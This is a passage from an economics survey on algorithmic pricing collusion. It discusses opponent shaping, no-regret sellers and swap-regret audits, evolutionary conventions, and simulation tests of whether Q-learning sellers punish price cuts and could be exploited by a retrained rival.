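The leader also tends to take more than half of the gain. Measured from mutual defection, the LOLA agent gained 0.71 and its partner 0.45. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues call LOLA myopic and treat each whole episode of play as a single move in a larger game. Their shaping agent trains on what it earns while its opponent's policy changes over many episodes. It doesn't need access to the opponent's learning rule, whereas basic LOLA needs the opponent's parameters. Against naive learners, the agent discovered a known extortion strategy, in which the partner does best by cooperating but the extortioner keeps the larger share of the gains. A group stuck in mutual defection would still gain from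 this, though unequally.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same separation of learning speeds to language models. The naive agent updates after every episode, while the shaper updates only after watching several of those updates.

The case for LOLA is weaker when the incumbents are not naive. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because each assumes that it can shape the other without adapting to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that LOLA's extra term can push agents away from a Nash equilibrium even when their parameters are already optimal. Lu and colleagues report socially optimal outcomes when agents trained with their method interact with each other, but that requires changing every agent.

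### Sellers that minimise regret

Research on pricing starts from a different kind of learner, the no-regret algorithm. A seller's regret is the extra profit per round that it would have made with a simple alternative if its rivals had charged the same prices. For external regret, the alternative is to charge the best single price in every round. For swap regret, also called calibrated regret, the alternative can replace each price the seller used with another, such as 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret shrinks towards zero over many rounds, whatever the rivals do.

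Regret is calculated as if the other agents' actions would have stayed exactly what they were, so it leaves out punishment. Two sellers who both charge 1.925 in the standard market each have a regret of 0.074 per period, the one-period gain from undercutting, with no deduction for the price war that would have followed. A no-regret learner therefore undercuts, and the threats that sustain collusion do not deter it.

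*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) builds on this by proposing that regulators estimate sellers' swap regret from logged prices and sales, without reading any code. If every seller's swap regret vanishes, the prices they charge over time approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game. This concept is slightly looser than Nash equilibrium in that it allows sellers' prices to move together, for instance because they all know that hotels are busier on weekdays. In the paper's example, the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, while colluding sellers would charge 0.60 and 0.66.

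External regret is too weak a test for this purpose. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller always charges 0.66. The other charges 0.30 to buyers it recognises as having low valuations and 0.66 to everyone else. The second seller has no external regret, because no single price would have earned it more. Its swap regret is positive, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

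These guarantees require every seller to use such an algorithm, and retraining one seller does not ensure that. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the mixed case. In its main model, the cheaper seller gets all the demand, total demand is fixed, cost is zero and the highest allowed price is 1, which is also the monopoly price. Competition would push the price almost to zero. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm. The other draws its price at random from the same distribution every round and never reacts to anything.

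Suppose the random seller draws its price uniformly between 0 and 1. A learner that charges p wins whenever the other price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. It learns to charge 1/2 and earns an average of 1/4 per round. The random seller wins when its own price is below 1/2 and earns an average of 1/8 per round. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, though neither seller has threatened the other.

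The random seller gives up profit in each round, which keeps the learner's price up. Against a learner at 1/2, it could charge just under 1/2 every time and earn nearly four times as much, until the learner responded by undercutting it.

With the best fixed distribution instead of the uniform one, each seller earns about 0.37 and the average price is about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed these figures for price grids of up to 200 steps. They prove only that the price stays above some constant fraction of the monopoly price, and the constants in the proof are small. They also prove that if the learner has no swap regret, the pair is approximately in equilibrium, so neither seller would gain much by switching to any other algorithm. When both sellers instead use common no-regret methods, such as multiplicative weights, prices fall to the competitive level.

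Suppose a regulator makes one of two colluding sellers switch to an algorithm that passes the swap-regret test, and the other seller's owner chooses the best reply, which is to draw prices from a fixed distribution. Prices stay high, and the reformed seller profits too. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) analyses a similar arrangement among many sellers who all charge the maximum price. If one defects to a no-regret strategy, exactly one other seller responds by drawing prices from a fixed distribution, while the rest keep charging the maximum. The defector then faces the same problem as in the two-seller case.

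Researchers disagree about how much this matters for policy. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline et al., 2025) argues that the two sellers cannot both have vanishing swap regret while prices stay high, so an audit would catch the random seller. Aaron Roth, a co-author of the no-threats result, told Quanta Magazine that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal. Hartline answers that collusion takes two sellers, and that a seller must be able to avoid it by its own conduct. I think the audit answers the mathematical objection, but only if regulators apply it to every seller, and then the remedy is no longer retraining one agent. The audit also has a limit, which Hartline acknowledges in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026): when regulators don't know a seller's costs, high prices can pass as the competitive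 prices of a seller with higher costs.

A guarantee about the long run is also little help in predicting the years before it. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) studies firms that choose how fast their algorithms learn. The algorithms are certain to reach the competitive price eventually and are too simple to respond to a rival's past moves, yet in equilibrium the firms can sustain high prices through a long transition.

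### How many must switch at once

Evolutionary models deal with larger groups, in which each agent meets many others and no single one has much effect. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993), players choose their best reply to an incomplete record of others' past choices, and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, the group typically spends almost all its time in one convention, which Young calls stochastically stable. This convention takes the most simultaneous mistakes to leave, relative to the number needed to enter it.

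In a small example, ten agents each use the old or the new message format from the previous section. Every period, each agent picks the format that would have earned more against the formats all ten used in the previous period, but with probability 1% it mistakenly uses the other. The switching threshold is one-third, so at least four of the ten agents must use the new format before the rest follow.

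If all ten agents start with the old format, four or more must err in the same period for the group to switch to the new one, which happens about once in 500,000 periods. Leaving the new format takes seven simultaneous mistakes, which happens about once in 860 billion periods. In the long run the group nearly always uses the better format, but it may take a very long time to get there.

Now let the operator commit some agents to the new format permanently.

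| Agents committed to the new format | Further mistakes needed | Average wait for the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 500,000 periods |
| 1 | 3 | 12,500 periods |
| 2 | 2 | 370 periods |
| 3 | 1 | 15 periods |
| 4 | 0 | the next period |

One reformed agent shortens the wait 40-fold, and it still spends thousands of periods sending messages that almost nobody can read.

The better convention doesn't always win, even in the long run. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) show in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* that, in symmetric games with two options and two strict equilibria, rare mistakes lead the group to the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose action earns more against a partner equally likely to choose either option. This is also the equilibrium that pays everyone more if both options have the same worst case, as the two formats above do when a failed exchange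 costs nothing. But if a failed exchange costs the user of the new format 2 points, the threshold is three-fifths, and it takes seven mistakes to leave the old format but only five to leave the new one. The group then spends nearly all its time with the old format, in which everyone earns half as much.

These models assume that mistakes are independent and equally likely under either convention. If agents experiment more when they are doing badly, harmful conventions become easier to leave. The models also assume that there are two equilibria, so they don't apply to agents that defect whatever their partners do.

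### What one agent needs in order to lead

To lead the others, an agent must first commit to a behaviour, because leading means passing up its best response. An agent that retrains on its current reward will stop leading while doing so still earns it less. The operator therefore has to impose the behaviour as a rule or train the agent on what it earns over the whole period in which the others adapt.

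The incumbents must also learn quickly. Hartline shows that if the leader plays the same strategy every round, any no-regret learner ends up at its best response. How long that takes depends largely on how the learner weighs its past. With just two agents and the original message formats, the incumbent switches once more than a third of the exchanges it remembers used the new format. If it weighs its whole history equally and that history holds 1,000 exchanges in the old format, the reformed agent must use the new one more than 500 times. If it remembers only the last 30 exchanges, 11 are enough. The reformed agent gets 0 instead of 1 while it waits and 2 afterwards, so at δ = 0.95 leading is worthwhile only if the wait is 13 rounds or shorter.

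Q-learning sellers that have settled are poor followers by this standard, because their random exploration has almost stopped. This may partly explain why the other seller cut its price by too little in the test by Grondin and colleagues.

One agent can move the others more easily when there are few incumbents. In a pair, the leader is its partner's entire environment, but in a group of ten it is a tenth of the group. For larger groups, the table above suggests reforming a block of agents instead of one, as experimenters do when they plant committed minorities among language models.

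Finally, the owner of a colluding seller loses money by committing it to one fixed price against a no-regret rival. Once the rival has adjusted, the owner can earn at most 0.237 per period, 30% less than under collusion. Waiting longer does not recover the loss, so the owner will need an outside reason to accept it.

Under these conditions, one agent can move the others toward higher prices as well as lower ones. A seller that starts at the competitive price and leads to increase its own profit raises the price, and researchers have trained simulated attackers to push a learning rival's price up. Opponent shaping carries the same risk, since cooperation between two sellers means a high price. Hartline and colleagues see a similar problem with algorithms that minimise policy regret, which compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned under a different policy, allowing for its rivals'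 reactions. These algorithms can settle on outcomes in which sellers do not best-respond in each round. An authority that wants competitive prices from a committed seller therefore has to specify the price as well as the commitment. If the seller commits to 1.473, a learning rival comes down to 1.473, while a leader free to choose its own price would keep both sellers' prices above that level.

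## Forced price cuts in simulated markets of Q-learners

Whether one agent can change the others' behavior depends on how they respond to a deviation. This is hard to learn in a real market, where a deviation may never occur, but researchers can force one in a simulation. Calvano and colleagues did this with their Q-learning sellers in the standard market, and most later work either repeats their test or disputes what it means.

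Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. In a session, two sellers start from scratch and play each other until both strategies have settled, or for a billion periods at most. Nearly all sessions settled. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for all 10,000 combinations they tried of the learning rate α and the exploration parameter β. For the closer tests, they used their main experiment, in which α is 0.15 and the average profit gain is 85%.

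The pairs behind that average behave quite differently from one another. Only 28% of sessions end with both sellers charging the same constant price. In another 37%, each seller's price is constant but the two differ. In 24%, the prices alternate between two combinations, and in the remaining 12% they run through a longer cycle. Among the pairs that settle on a common price, the most frequent is 1.78, and only about 5% reach 1.93, the available price closest to the monopoly level.

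### One period under outside control

The forced deviation starts from wherever a pair has settled, with learning switched off.

1. Both sellers charge their usual prices.
2. For one period, the experimenter sets one seller's price to whatever would earn it the most in that period, given the rival's usual price. The rival knows nothing of this yet and charges its usual price.
3. From the next period on, both sellers follow their learned strategies again. The rival's table now has the cut price in its state, so its greedy price may change.
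4. The experimenter adds up the deviator's discounted profit and compares it with what it would have earned without the cut.

On average the rival cuts its own price at once, and prices then climb back, in most cases reaching their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut is unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the deviator loses 3 to 4% of its discounted profit, which at δ = 0.95 equals 60 to 80% of one period's profit. Calvano and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they held the price down for five periods instead of one.

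The reply is milder than grim trigger or Abreu's stick and carrot, since prices stay somewhat above the competitive level and recover by degrees.

### A cut from 1.78

Calvano and colleagues repeated the test for every possible price cut from every common price. The clearest example comes from the about 50 pairs that had settled at 1.78. The table shows five forced prices. The profits in the second column follow from the demand formula. Without a cut, each seller earns 0.322 per period.

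| Forced price | Deviator's profit in that period | Rival's next price | Deviator's own next price | Deviator's total discounted profit | Cases in which the cut loses money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 0.317 | about 1.54 | about 1.56 | −4% | 99% |
| 1.51 | 0.342 | about 1.54 | about 1.55 | −3% | 98% |
| 1.58 | 0.353 | about 1.54 | about 1.55 | −3% | 96% |
| 1.66 | 0.350 | about 1.54 | about 1.58 | −3% | 98% |
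| 1.74 | 0.334 | about 1.54 | about 1.55 | −3% | 98% |

A price cut raises the deviator's profit by at most about 10%, for one period. In the next period, both sellers charge roughly 1.55 and earn about 0.25 each. The deviator loses more than twice what it gained in that period alone, and profits stay low for several more periods.

The rival's reply hardly depends on the size of the cut. When the deviator cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.74, one step down the price menu, the rival cuts its own by about six steps. The deviator also cuts further as soon as its own strategy is back in control, although the rival was still charging 1.78 the period before. Both prices therefore fall well below the initial cut to 1.74. Calvano and colleagues call this overshooting and cite it as one of their main reasons for calling the reply a punishment. They argue that if the system were merely drifting back to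 its resting point after a disturbance, there would be no reason for it to move further away first. They also think the deviator's further cut makes sense only if its strategy already accounts for the rival's.

The overshooting rules out a simple drift, but it doesn't establish that the rival's reply is a deterrent. The paper's figures for other starting prices show that the reply is nearly the same in every case. Starting prices range from 1.66 to 1.97, while the average replies range only from about 1.52 to 1.60. A program that answers almost any unfamiliar situation with a price in the mid-1.50s would overshoot after small cuts even if its reply had nothing to do with deterrence.

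The same regularity weakens another piece of evidence from Calvano and colleagues. Across the learning settings, the size of the rival's percentage price cut correlates at 0.76 with the profit gain, which they take as a further sign of genuine collusion. But if the rival always cuts to about 1.55, the percentage cut will be larger simply because the starting price was higher. The simulations do clearly show that the deviator loses money, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the threat of this loss is not what keeps prices high.

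### Every starting point leads back

With learning switched off, the two sellers' strategies turn each of the 225 possible pairs of last period's prices into exactly one new pair. Calvano and colleagues mapped all these transitions for one session. Every pair eventually led back to the usual prices, in six steps on average and 18 at most. From almost any starting pair, prices first moved down towards the region where both are low and then rose together. It made little difference whether one seller or both had departed from the usual price.

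In 92% of sessions, prices return to their usual levels from all 225 possible starting points, and in 98% they return from at least 223. So a single shock is unlikely to end the collusion in these markets, however large it is and even if it hits both sellers. If an authority ordered both to charge the competitive price for one period, the high prices would return shortly afterwards.

### When the sellers cannot punish, or there are more of them

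If prices stay high because sellers respond to each other's past prices, then prices should fall when sellers have no memory or give little weight to future profits. Prices fell in both cases in Calvano and colleagues' control simulations.

For impatient sellers, the profit gain rises slightly again when δ falls below 0.35, contrary to the theory. Calvano and colleagues suspect that δ also affects how fast the program learns, because a lower δ gives each new profit more weight relative to the old estimate. If so, part of the earlier fall in profit gain might also be due to changes in learning rather than impatience.

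The controls matter because other simulations fail them. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learners chose quantities instead of prices. Those sellers also restricted output, which raises prices, but they restricted it more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. The high prices in that study seem to come from sellers that failed to find a good strategy.

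With three sellers the average profit gain is 64%, and with four it is 56%. Part of the fall is due to worse learning, because each seller's table grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more, the gain rose to about 75%. Sellers in these larger markets still punish forced price cuts, and the punishment tends to be longer and harsher than with two sellers, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to reform one seller out of several.

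Collusion also survived differences in cost between the sellers, random swings in demand and a much finer price menu, with average profit gains of 70% or more. An extra seller that entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, weakened collusion most. The profit gain then fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the larger Q-table and the uncertainty together, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the random entry and exit alone.

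### Sellers that take turns

Online pricing programs rarely change their prices at the same instant. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore let two Q-learners take turns, so that each price stands for two periods and the other seller can respond to it. His market is also simpler than the standard one, and competition in it is harsher. The products are identical, the cheaper seller takes every customer, production costs nothing, and there are only seven prices, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Demand is 1 minus the price, so the monopoly price is 1/2 and gives each seller a profit of 0.125 per period. Each program observes only the rival's current price, so its Q-table has only 49 cells.

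Of 1,000 runs of 500,000 periods each, 667 ended in a Nash equilibrium, all with a fixed price above the competitive benchmark. In 241 of these, both sellers charged the monopoly price of 1/2. Klein reports the effect of a forced price cut only for those 241 runs. After one seller cuts its price, the other undercuts it, and prices fall for several periods before returning to 1/2. The seller that deviated earns less overall than it would have by keeping its price unchanged.

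That loss is expected, because Klein selected these runs for being equilibria. Averaged over the runs, prices seem to recover gradually, as they do in Calvano and colleagues' market. But in each run, one seller jumps straight back to the monopoly price after a few periods of undercutting. The average smooths out these jumps because they come at different times in different runs. Klein did not test the other 759 runs, which include all those that settled into something other than a fixed price.

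With a longer menu of 25 prices, almost no run ends in an equilibrium. Instead, the sellers undercut each other step by step until the price is low, then one of them jumps back to a high price and the descent begins again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, and researchers have found similar patterns at petrol stations. The same seller always makes the jump. It loses sales by doing so, while its rival earns about the monopoly profit or more, so the two share the gains from high average prices very unevenly.

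This is a second kind of harmful convention, in which roles are fixed and one member bears the cost. Retraining the seller that makes the jump would probably change prices much more than retraining the other, because the other hasn't learned to restart the cycle. Klein doesn't test this.

### A faster kind of learner

Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of periods, and critics have long doubted that firms would wait that long. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern method, soft actor-critic, in the standard market. Unlike the Q-learners described so far, each seller has two neural networks. One estimates how much a price is worth in a given situation, and the other turns those estimates into a price. A single observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices, whereas in a Q-learner's table it changes only one cell. The sellers can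 charge any price within a range, explore more where they are less certain, and maximise average profit without a discount factor.

Some of these pairs learned to punish price cuts within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one price an hour. But the results were far weaker than those of Calvano and colleagues. Over 100 runs, the profit gain averaged about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60%. Frick then turned learning off, had each seller charge its average price for a given situation, and applied the same forced cut. Only 36% of the cuts were unprofitable, compared with more than 95% in the earlier study.

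Frick notes that the profitable cuts gained very little, typically hundredths of a percent. This is partly because the gain is averaged over 100 periods, so a 1% gain in one period shows up as 0.01%. Prices are also low to begin with. A profit gain of 30% corresponds to both sellers charging about 1.56, and at that price the best possible cut raises one period's profit by only 0.9%. Cheating near the competitive price should gain little with or without punishment.

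In the runs that passed the test, the rival punished the cut for one period, and prices then rose gradually as the sellers matched each other's prices. As a check, Frick made the cut last five periods, and 83% of the cuts that had been unprofitable remained unprofitable. With three sellers, the share of equilibrium play fell from 36% to 30%.

One of Frick's examples differs from anything in Calvano and colleagues' map. Prices set by this pair of agents can settle at either of two points, one high and one close to the competitive level. They return to the high point after a small one-period cut, but a large cut sends them to the low point, where they stay. Other runs have either one or two such points, and Frick doesn't say how many have two. In a pair like this, a single deep cut would be enough for a lasting escape, at least while both policies are frozen. This is the best case for a one-agent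 remedy in these tests, and it works only if the first cut is large enough.

### Holding one seller's price

In all of these tests, the deviator returns to its old policy when the forced cut ends, because it hasn't been retrained. That policy helps restore the high prices. In the example from 1.78, the deviator sets its price just above its rival's low price and then raises it as the rival does. The recovery after five to seven periods therefore depends on both agents' unchanged policies. A reformed agent would have learned a different policy and might keep undercutting as the rival raised its price. The tests measure an incumbent's response to a price cut, a response that a reformed agent would also face, but they can't show what prices the pair would reach after a reform.

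Grondin and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners in the same market and averaged the results over 80 runs. They first repeated the forced price cut and got the same result as Calvano and colleagues. Then they forced one seller's price up instead, and the other seller lowered its price. This is odd if the reply is meant to deter harm, because a seller gains when its rival becomes more expensive. For example, if both sellers charge 1.78 and one raises its price to 1.93, the other's profit for that period increases by about 24%. Frick argues, however, that any departure from the convention should bring punishment, including one that benefits the rival. But the result also fits the pattern above, in which almost any unfamiliar situation produces a low price.

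In a third variant, Grondin and colleagues temporarily raised one seller's price and held the other's fixed. When the first seller could set its own price again, it went below its old price. The other seller's price had not changed, so the first seller must have been reacting to its own earlier price, which is part of the state. Grondin and colleagues conclude that the programs may simply have learned to return to their usual prices after a shock, and that calling this a collusive strategy may be an overstatement.

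In their last variant, which comes closest to imposing a fixed rule on one agent, Grondin and colleagues held one seller's price permanently just above the competitive level. The other seller followed its trained policy and cut its price too little to keep its market share. Grondin and colleagues describe this outcome in words and a graph averaged over the runs, but give no final prices or profits. They conclude that such programs are easy to fool and risky to run without supervision.

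The structure of the table suggests why the reply falls short. If the trained policy stays frozen, its state consists of the fixed price and its own last price, so only 15 of its 225 rows still matter, and it must start repeating one price or a cycle of prices within 15 periods. The values in those rows were learned when a low price from the other seller was temporary, so they reflect the value of both sellers returning to a high price. Under the rule, that recovery never happens, and a frozen table does not update to account for this.

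If, for example, the seller under the rule charges 1.50 and the other lowers its price only to 1.70, the first serves 63% of customers and the second 28%. Compared with both charging 1.78, the first seller's profit falls by 2% and the second's by nearly 40%. The owner of the unreformed program would bear most of the loss and so have a strong reason to retrain it.

Imposing a rule on one Q-learner would usually lower prices only while the rule lasted, because the rival keeps its old strategy. The map from Calvano and colleagues covers every pair of prices that could hold when the rule ends. If neither seller's table has changed by then and both return to their old policies, they would go back to their high prices in at least 92% of sessions.

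Grondin and colleagues also replaced one Q-learner with a seller that uses a neural network, keeps learning, and relies more on recent observations when its profit drops. Its partner, a trained Q-learner with a fixed policy, then switched for a while to a price just above the competitive one. This time the learning seller cut its price at once and kept adjusting until it reached a new stable level. When its partner went back to the old policy, the learning seller changed its price again. Continued learning therefore made the low price easier to spread but did not make it last.

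## Whether a retrained agent could do better against unchanged partners

Retraining an agent for its own profit leads straight back to the old convention only if that convention is an equilibrium, and forced price cuts alone can't show that it is. Calvano and colleagues, and later Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, therefore calculated how much a seller could gain against its unchanged partner. The two studies used the same simulated market but reached opposite conclusions.

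### The 2020 equilibrium check

After each pair had settled, Calvano and colleagues held one seller's strategy fixed and calculated the true value of each price to the other seller in every situation. Where that seller's learned choice was not the most valuable price, they recorded the profit it gave up as a percentage, which they call the Q-loss. A pair is in a Nash equilibrium if both sellers choose the most valuable price in every situation the pair actually reaches ("on the path"), and in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they do so in all 225 situations.

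In the main experiment, 50.5% of sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, and the average Q-loss on the path was 0.2%. About two-thirds of pairs with steady prices were in equilibrium, compared with 29% of pairs that alternated between two price combinations and under 3% of pairs with longer cycles. Hardly any pair reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but the average loss over all 225 situations was only 1.8%.

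Many of the misses happen because the ideal price falls between two prices on the menu and the program settles on the wrong one. Sessions in equilibrium were about as collusive as sessions overall, with an average profit gain of 85.4% against 84.9%, so the high prices don't seem to depend on mistakes. Calvano and colleagues conclude that there is "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms" after training, however clever the opponent. If they are right, an owner who retrains one seller for profit can expect it to return to its old behaviour or to something that earns almost the same.

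Less stable markets were further from equilibrium. When an extra seller entered and left at random, fewer than 10% of sessions ended in equilibrium, so a retrained agent would probably have more chances to do better against unchanged partners in such markets.

### An exact best response to a frozen partner

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers for two million periods each, froze them and repeated the one-period price cut. On average, the cut raised the deviator's profit by 0.035 in that period and lowered it by 0.208 afterwards, in discounted terms. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which agrees with the 2020 result.

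They then computed each seller's best response to its frozen partner by dynamic programming, a method that works out the value of every situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. The partner's table fixes the profit and the next situation for each price the agent could choose, so one standard version needs only two steps:

1. Give every situation a provisional value, such as zero. Then replace each value with the highest total, over the 15 prices, of this period's profit plus 0.95 times the value of the next situation.
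2. Repeat the replacement until the values stop changing. The price that gives the highest total in each situation is the best response.

This gives the most that any retrained agent could earn against that partner. Starting from the pair's usual prices, the best response earned 17.5% more than the old strategy on average, and up to 93.7% more. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and only one pair contained two of them, so by this measure almost no pair was in equilibrium.

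In a made-up example, a brief price cut loses money but a longer plan is profitable. Suppose a pair has settled at a price of 1.78, where each seller earns 0.322 per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1.58 and then returns to its old strategy earns 0.353 once and ends up about 3% worse off. But suppose the partner's table also has it charge 1.89 again after any period in which the seller charged 1.62 and the partner charged 1.89. A seller that reaches this situation can stay there for good and earn about 0.40 per period. Even if getting there takes five periods at a profit of 0.25, its total discounted profit is about 13% higher than under the convention. The one-period test doesn't detect this plan because it assumes the seller returns to its old strategy immediately.

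Odd entries like that are plausible because the partner had little practice in those situations. For each seller, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared how its price depended on the rival's last price with the one-period best response. The rank correlation averaged 0.18, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across sellers.

They trace the weakness to fading exploration. As prices settle, the programs stop visiting other situations, so the entries for those situations keep their starting values or rest on a handful of samples. The explanation based on starting values doesn't fit the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, where random visits leave those values with a weight of only about 3%. Outdated samples from early in training are a likelier cause there.

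### Why the two checks disagree

The average loss of 0.2% and the average gain of 17.5% must measure different things or come from different kinds of pairs, and differences in training explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped every pair after a fixed number of periods and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited for strategies to stay unchanged for 100,000 periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without restarts, using Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to estimate an average closely, but 10.4% is about 50 times 0.2%, so the stopping rule can't account for the whole difference.

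Training may matter in other ways. With a menu of 100 prices, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70%, which corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.5 if both sellers charge the same steady price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an index of 0.24 with the same number of prices.

They attribute the gap to a difference in method. As they read the 2020 paper, the Q-loss measures what a seller could gain by changing its price once and then returning to its old strategy, and it is checked only on the path of play. Their own best response can leave that path and keep deviating. On this reading both numbers are correct, because a seller in these pairs can't profit from a single price change but can profit from a planned series of changes.

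The 2020 paper supports this reading in one place and contradicts it in another. Calvano and colleagues write that fixing the rival's strategy gives "a system of linear equations" for the true Q-values. But the equation for the best possible play isn't linear, because it contains a maximum over the seller's own next prices. It becomes linear only after someone also fixes the seller's price in every future situation, and the obvious way to do that is to use the seller's own learned strategy. Solving that system once gives the value of a single change in price.

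But Calvano and colleagues also write that they determined "the best responses to the rival's limit strategy", which ordinarily means the full best response. They could have found it by solving the linear system, switching to the best prices the solution implies, and repeating both steps until the prices stopped changing. They don't say whether they repeated the steps.

Their figure of 1.8% for all 225 situations is compatible with the single-change reading. At δ = 0.95, 1.8% of a seller's total discounted profit is about a third of one period's profit. A seller that gained that much in every period would end up 36% ahead, so a plan could gain 10% or 17% even if the loss from each single choice is small. If the Q-loss already measures the full best response, the two studies contradict each other, and the five extra pairs should have shown almost no gain. Calvano and colleagues published replication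 files, so running both calculations on the same sessions should show which reading is right. Until then, the 0.2% is weaker support than it appears for their claim that even a very clever opponent could gain little, because the claim holds only if they computed the full best response.

### Price rises, scripted punishers and random tables

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether the partner's reply to a deviation works as a punishment. In one test, similar to that of Grondin and colleagues, they forced one seller's price up to the monopoly level for one period. In 960 of 1,024 pairs, the partner cut its own price, on average from its usual 1.78 to about 1.51, and both prices then returned to their earlier levels. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Epivent and Lambin had already run the same test and found that price wars followed price rises as well as price cuts. When Epivent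 and Lambin shifted the price menu below the competitive level, the sellers even punished moves up towards the competitive price.

Epivent and Lambin, like Frick, accept that an equilibrium strategy could respond to a price rise with a price war, although no documented human cartel has done so. The test therefore doesn't rule out that the high price is an equilibrium. But it suggests that a reformed agent can expect a price war whether its move helps or hurts its partner.

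Another test matched each trained seller with a scripted grim-trigger program that started at a high price. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut it, and they never went back to cooperating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the sellers have no working model of their opponent. But the test is demanding for a frozen table, which cannot learn that a new opponent punishes permanently. The program's high price may also differ from the one the seller had settled on with its old partner, and these sellers respond to almost any unfamiliar situation with a low price. A retrained agent therefore can't rely on a frozen incumbent to keep up a high price, even if the agent is willing to do so itself.

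Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also filled pairs of tables with random numbers and applied the same forced cut. These untrained pairs returned exactly to their earlier prices in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs. Two fixed tables often have few prices or cycles to settle on, so a return to the old price is weak evidence of punishment. Training did make pairs return faster, in about 5 periods instead of 14, and more often to high prices. The researchers also wrote two punishing rules by hand into a table of the same size. Both worked as designed, so the table's small size doesn't explain why the learned strategies look so different.

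This weakens the view that the sellers learned a punishment scheme. But even a partner that replies haphazardly can make every deviation unprofitable, so the best-response calculation matters most for predicting what a retrained agent will do.

### A market with only two prices

With 15 prices, there are far too many possible strategies to list. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) therefore limits sellers to two prices, the competitive 1.47 and the monopoly 1.93. Each seller then has only 16 strategies, which makes 256 possible pairs, few enough to check each one for equilibrium.

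There are three kinds of equilibrium, and in each both sellers use the same strategy. They either always charge the low price, use grim trigger, or use "win-stay, lose-shift", which charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. In 1,000 simulations at δ = 0.95, 41% of pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% learned grim trigger and 3.6% learned always to charge the low price. The other 53% settled on pairs of strategies that were not in equilibrium. Both sellers still charged the high price about 75% of the time, which means that many of the high prices came from pairs in which at least one seller could have done better by switching strategy. Letting exploration fade 10 or 100 times more slowly raised the share of collusive equilibria only from 46% to about 55%.

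Den Boer and colleagues also give an example of a pair that passes the forced-cut test without being in equilibrium. Both sellers charge the high price except after a period in which seller A undercut seller B. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and the high price after that. The cut costs A money, and the sequence looks like a short punishment followed by forgiveness.

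Seller A never responds when seller B cuts its price, so B can earn about 9% more by charging 1.47 forever while A stays at 1.93. A can't do better than its current strategy. Retraining A for profit would therefore lead back to the high price, while retraining B would end the collusion.

They also object that a firm may prefer to replace a Q-learner with a different algorithm. They tested Exp3, a no-regret algorithm that raises the probability of choosing prices that have earned more and doesn't condition on the rival's last price. They put each seller's discounted profit, counted from the first period, on the profit-gain scale. At δ = 0.9999, a seller using Exp3 against a Q-learner scored 0.62, compared with 0.49 for a Q-learner facing another Q-learner. The Q-learner facing Exp3 scored 0.26.

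Calvano and colleagues had left open whether Q-learners are vulnerable while they learn, and this result shows that they are. It is less informative about breaking an established convention. The comparison covers roughly the first 84,500 periods, and the Q-learner was still choosing at random about 70% of the time by the end, so Exp3 mostly gained from a partner that had not yet settled on a strategy.

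### Genuine and spurious collusion

Economists call collusion genuine if sellers keep their prices high because a cut would be unprofitable, given how the others would respond. They call it spurious if a cut would be profitable but the sellers have failed to learn this.

Poor exploration can keep prices high even among programs that have no memory and count only current-period profit. Suppose such a program tried a price of 1.50 early on, when its rival also charged 1.50, and recorded a profit of 0.234. Later both programs settle at 1.85 and earn 0.334 each. Cutting the price to 1.50 would now earn 0.362, but the program still has 0.234 recorded for that price, which is less than it earns at 1.85, so it won't try the cut again unless something makes it experiment.

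Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied a remedy for this problem, summarised by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso and also by den Boer and colleagues. Under ordinary, or asynchronous, updating, a program revises its estimate only for the price it has just charged. Under synchronous updating, it also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price and revises all its estimates. In the example, the program would immediately calculate that 1.50 now earns 0.362. For short-sighted programs, synchronous updating drove prices down to the competitive level.

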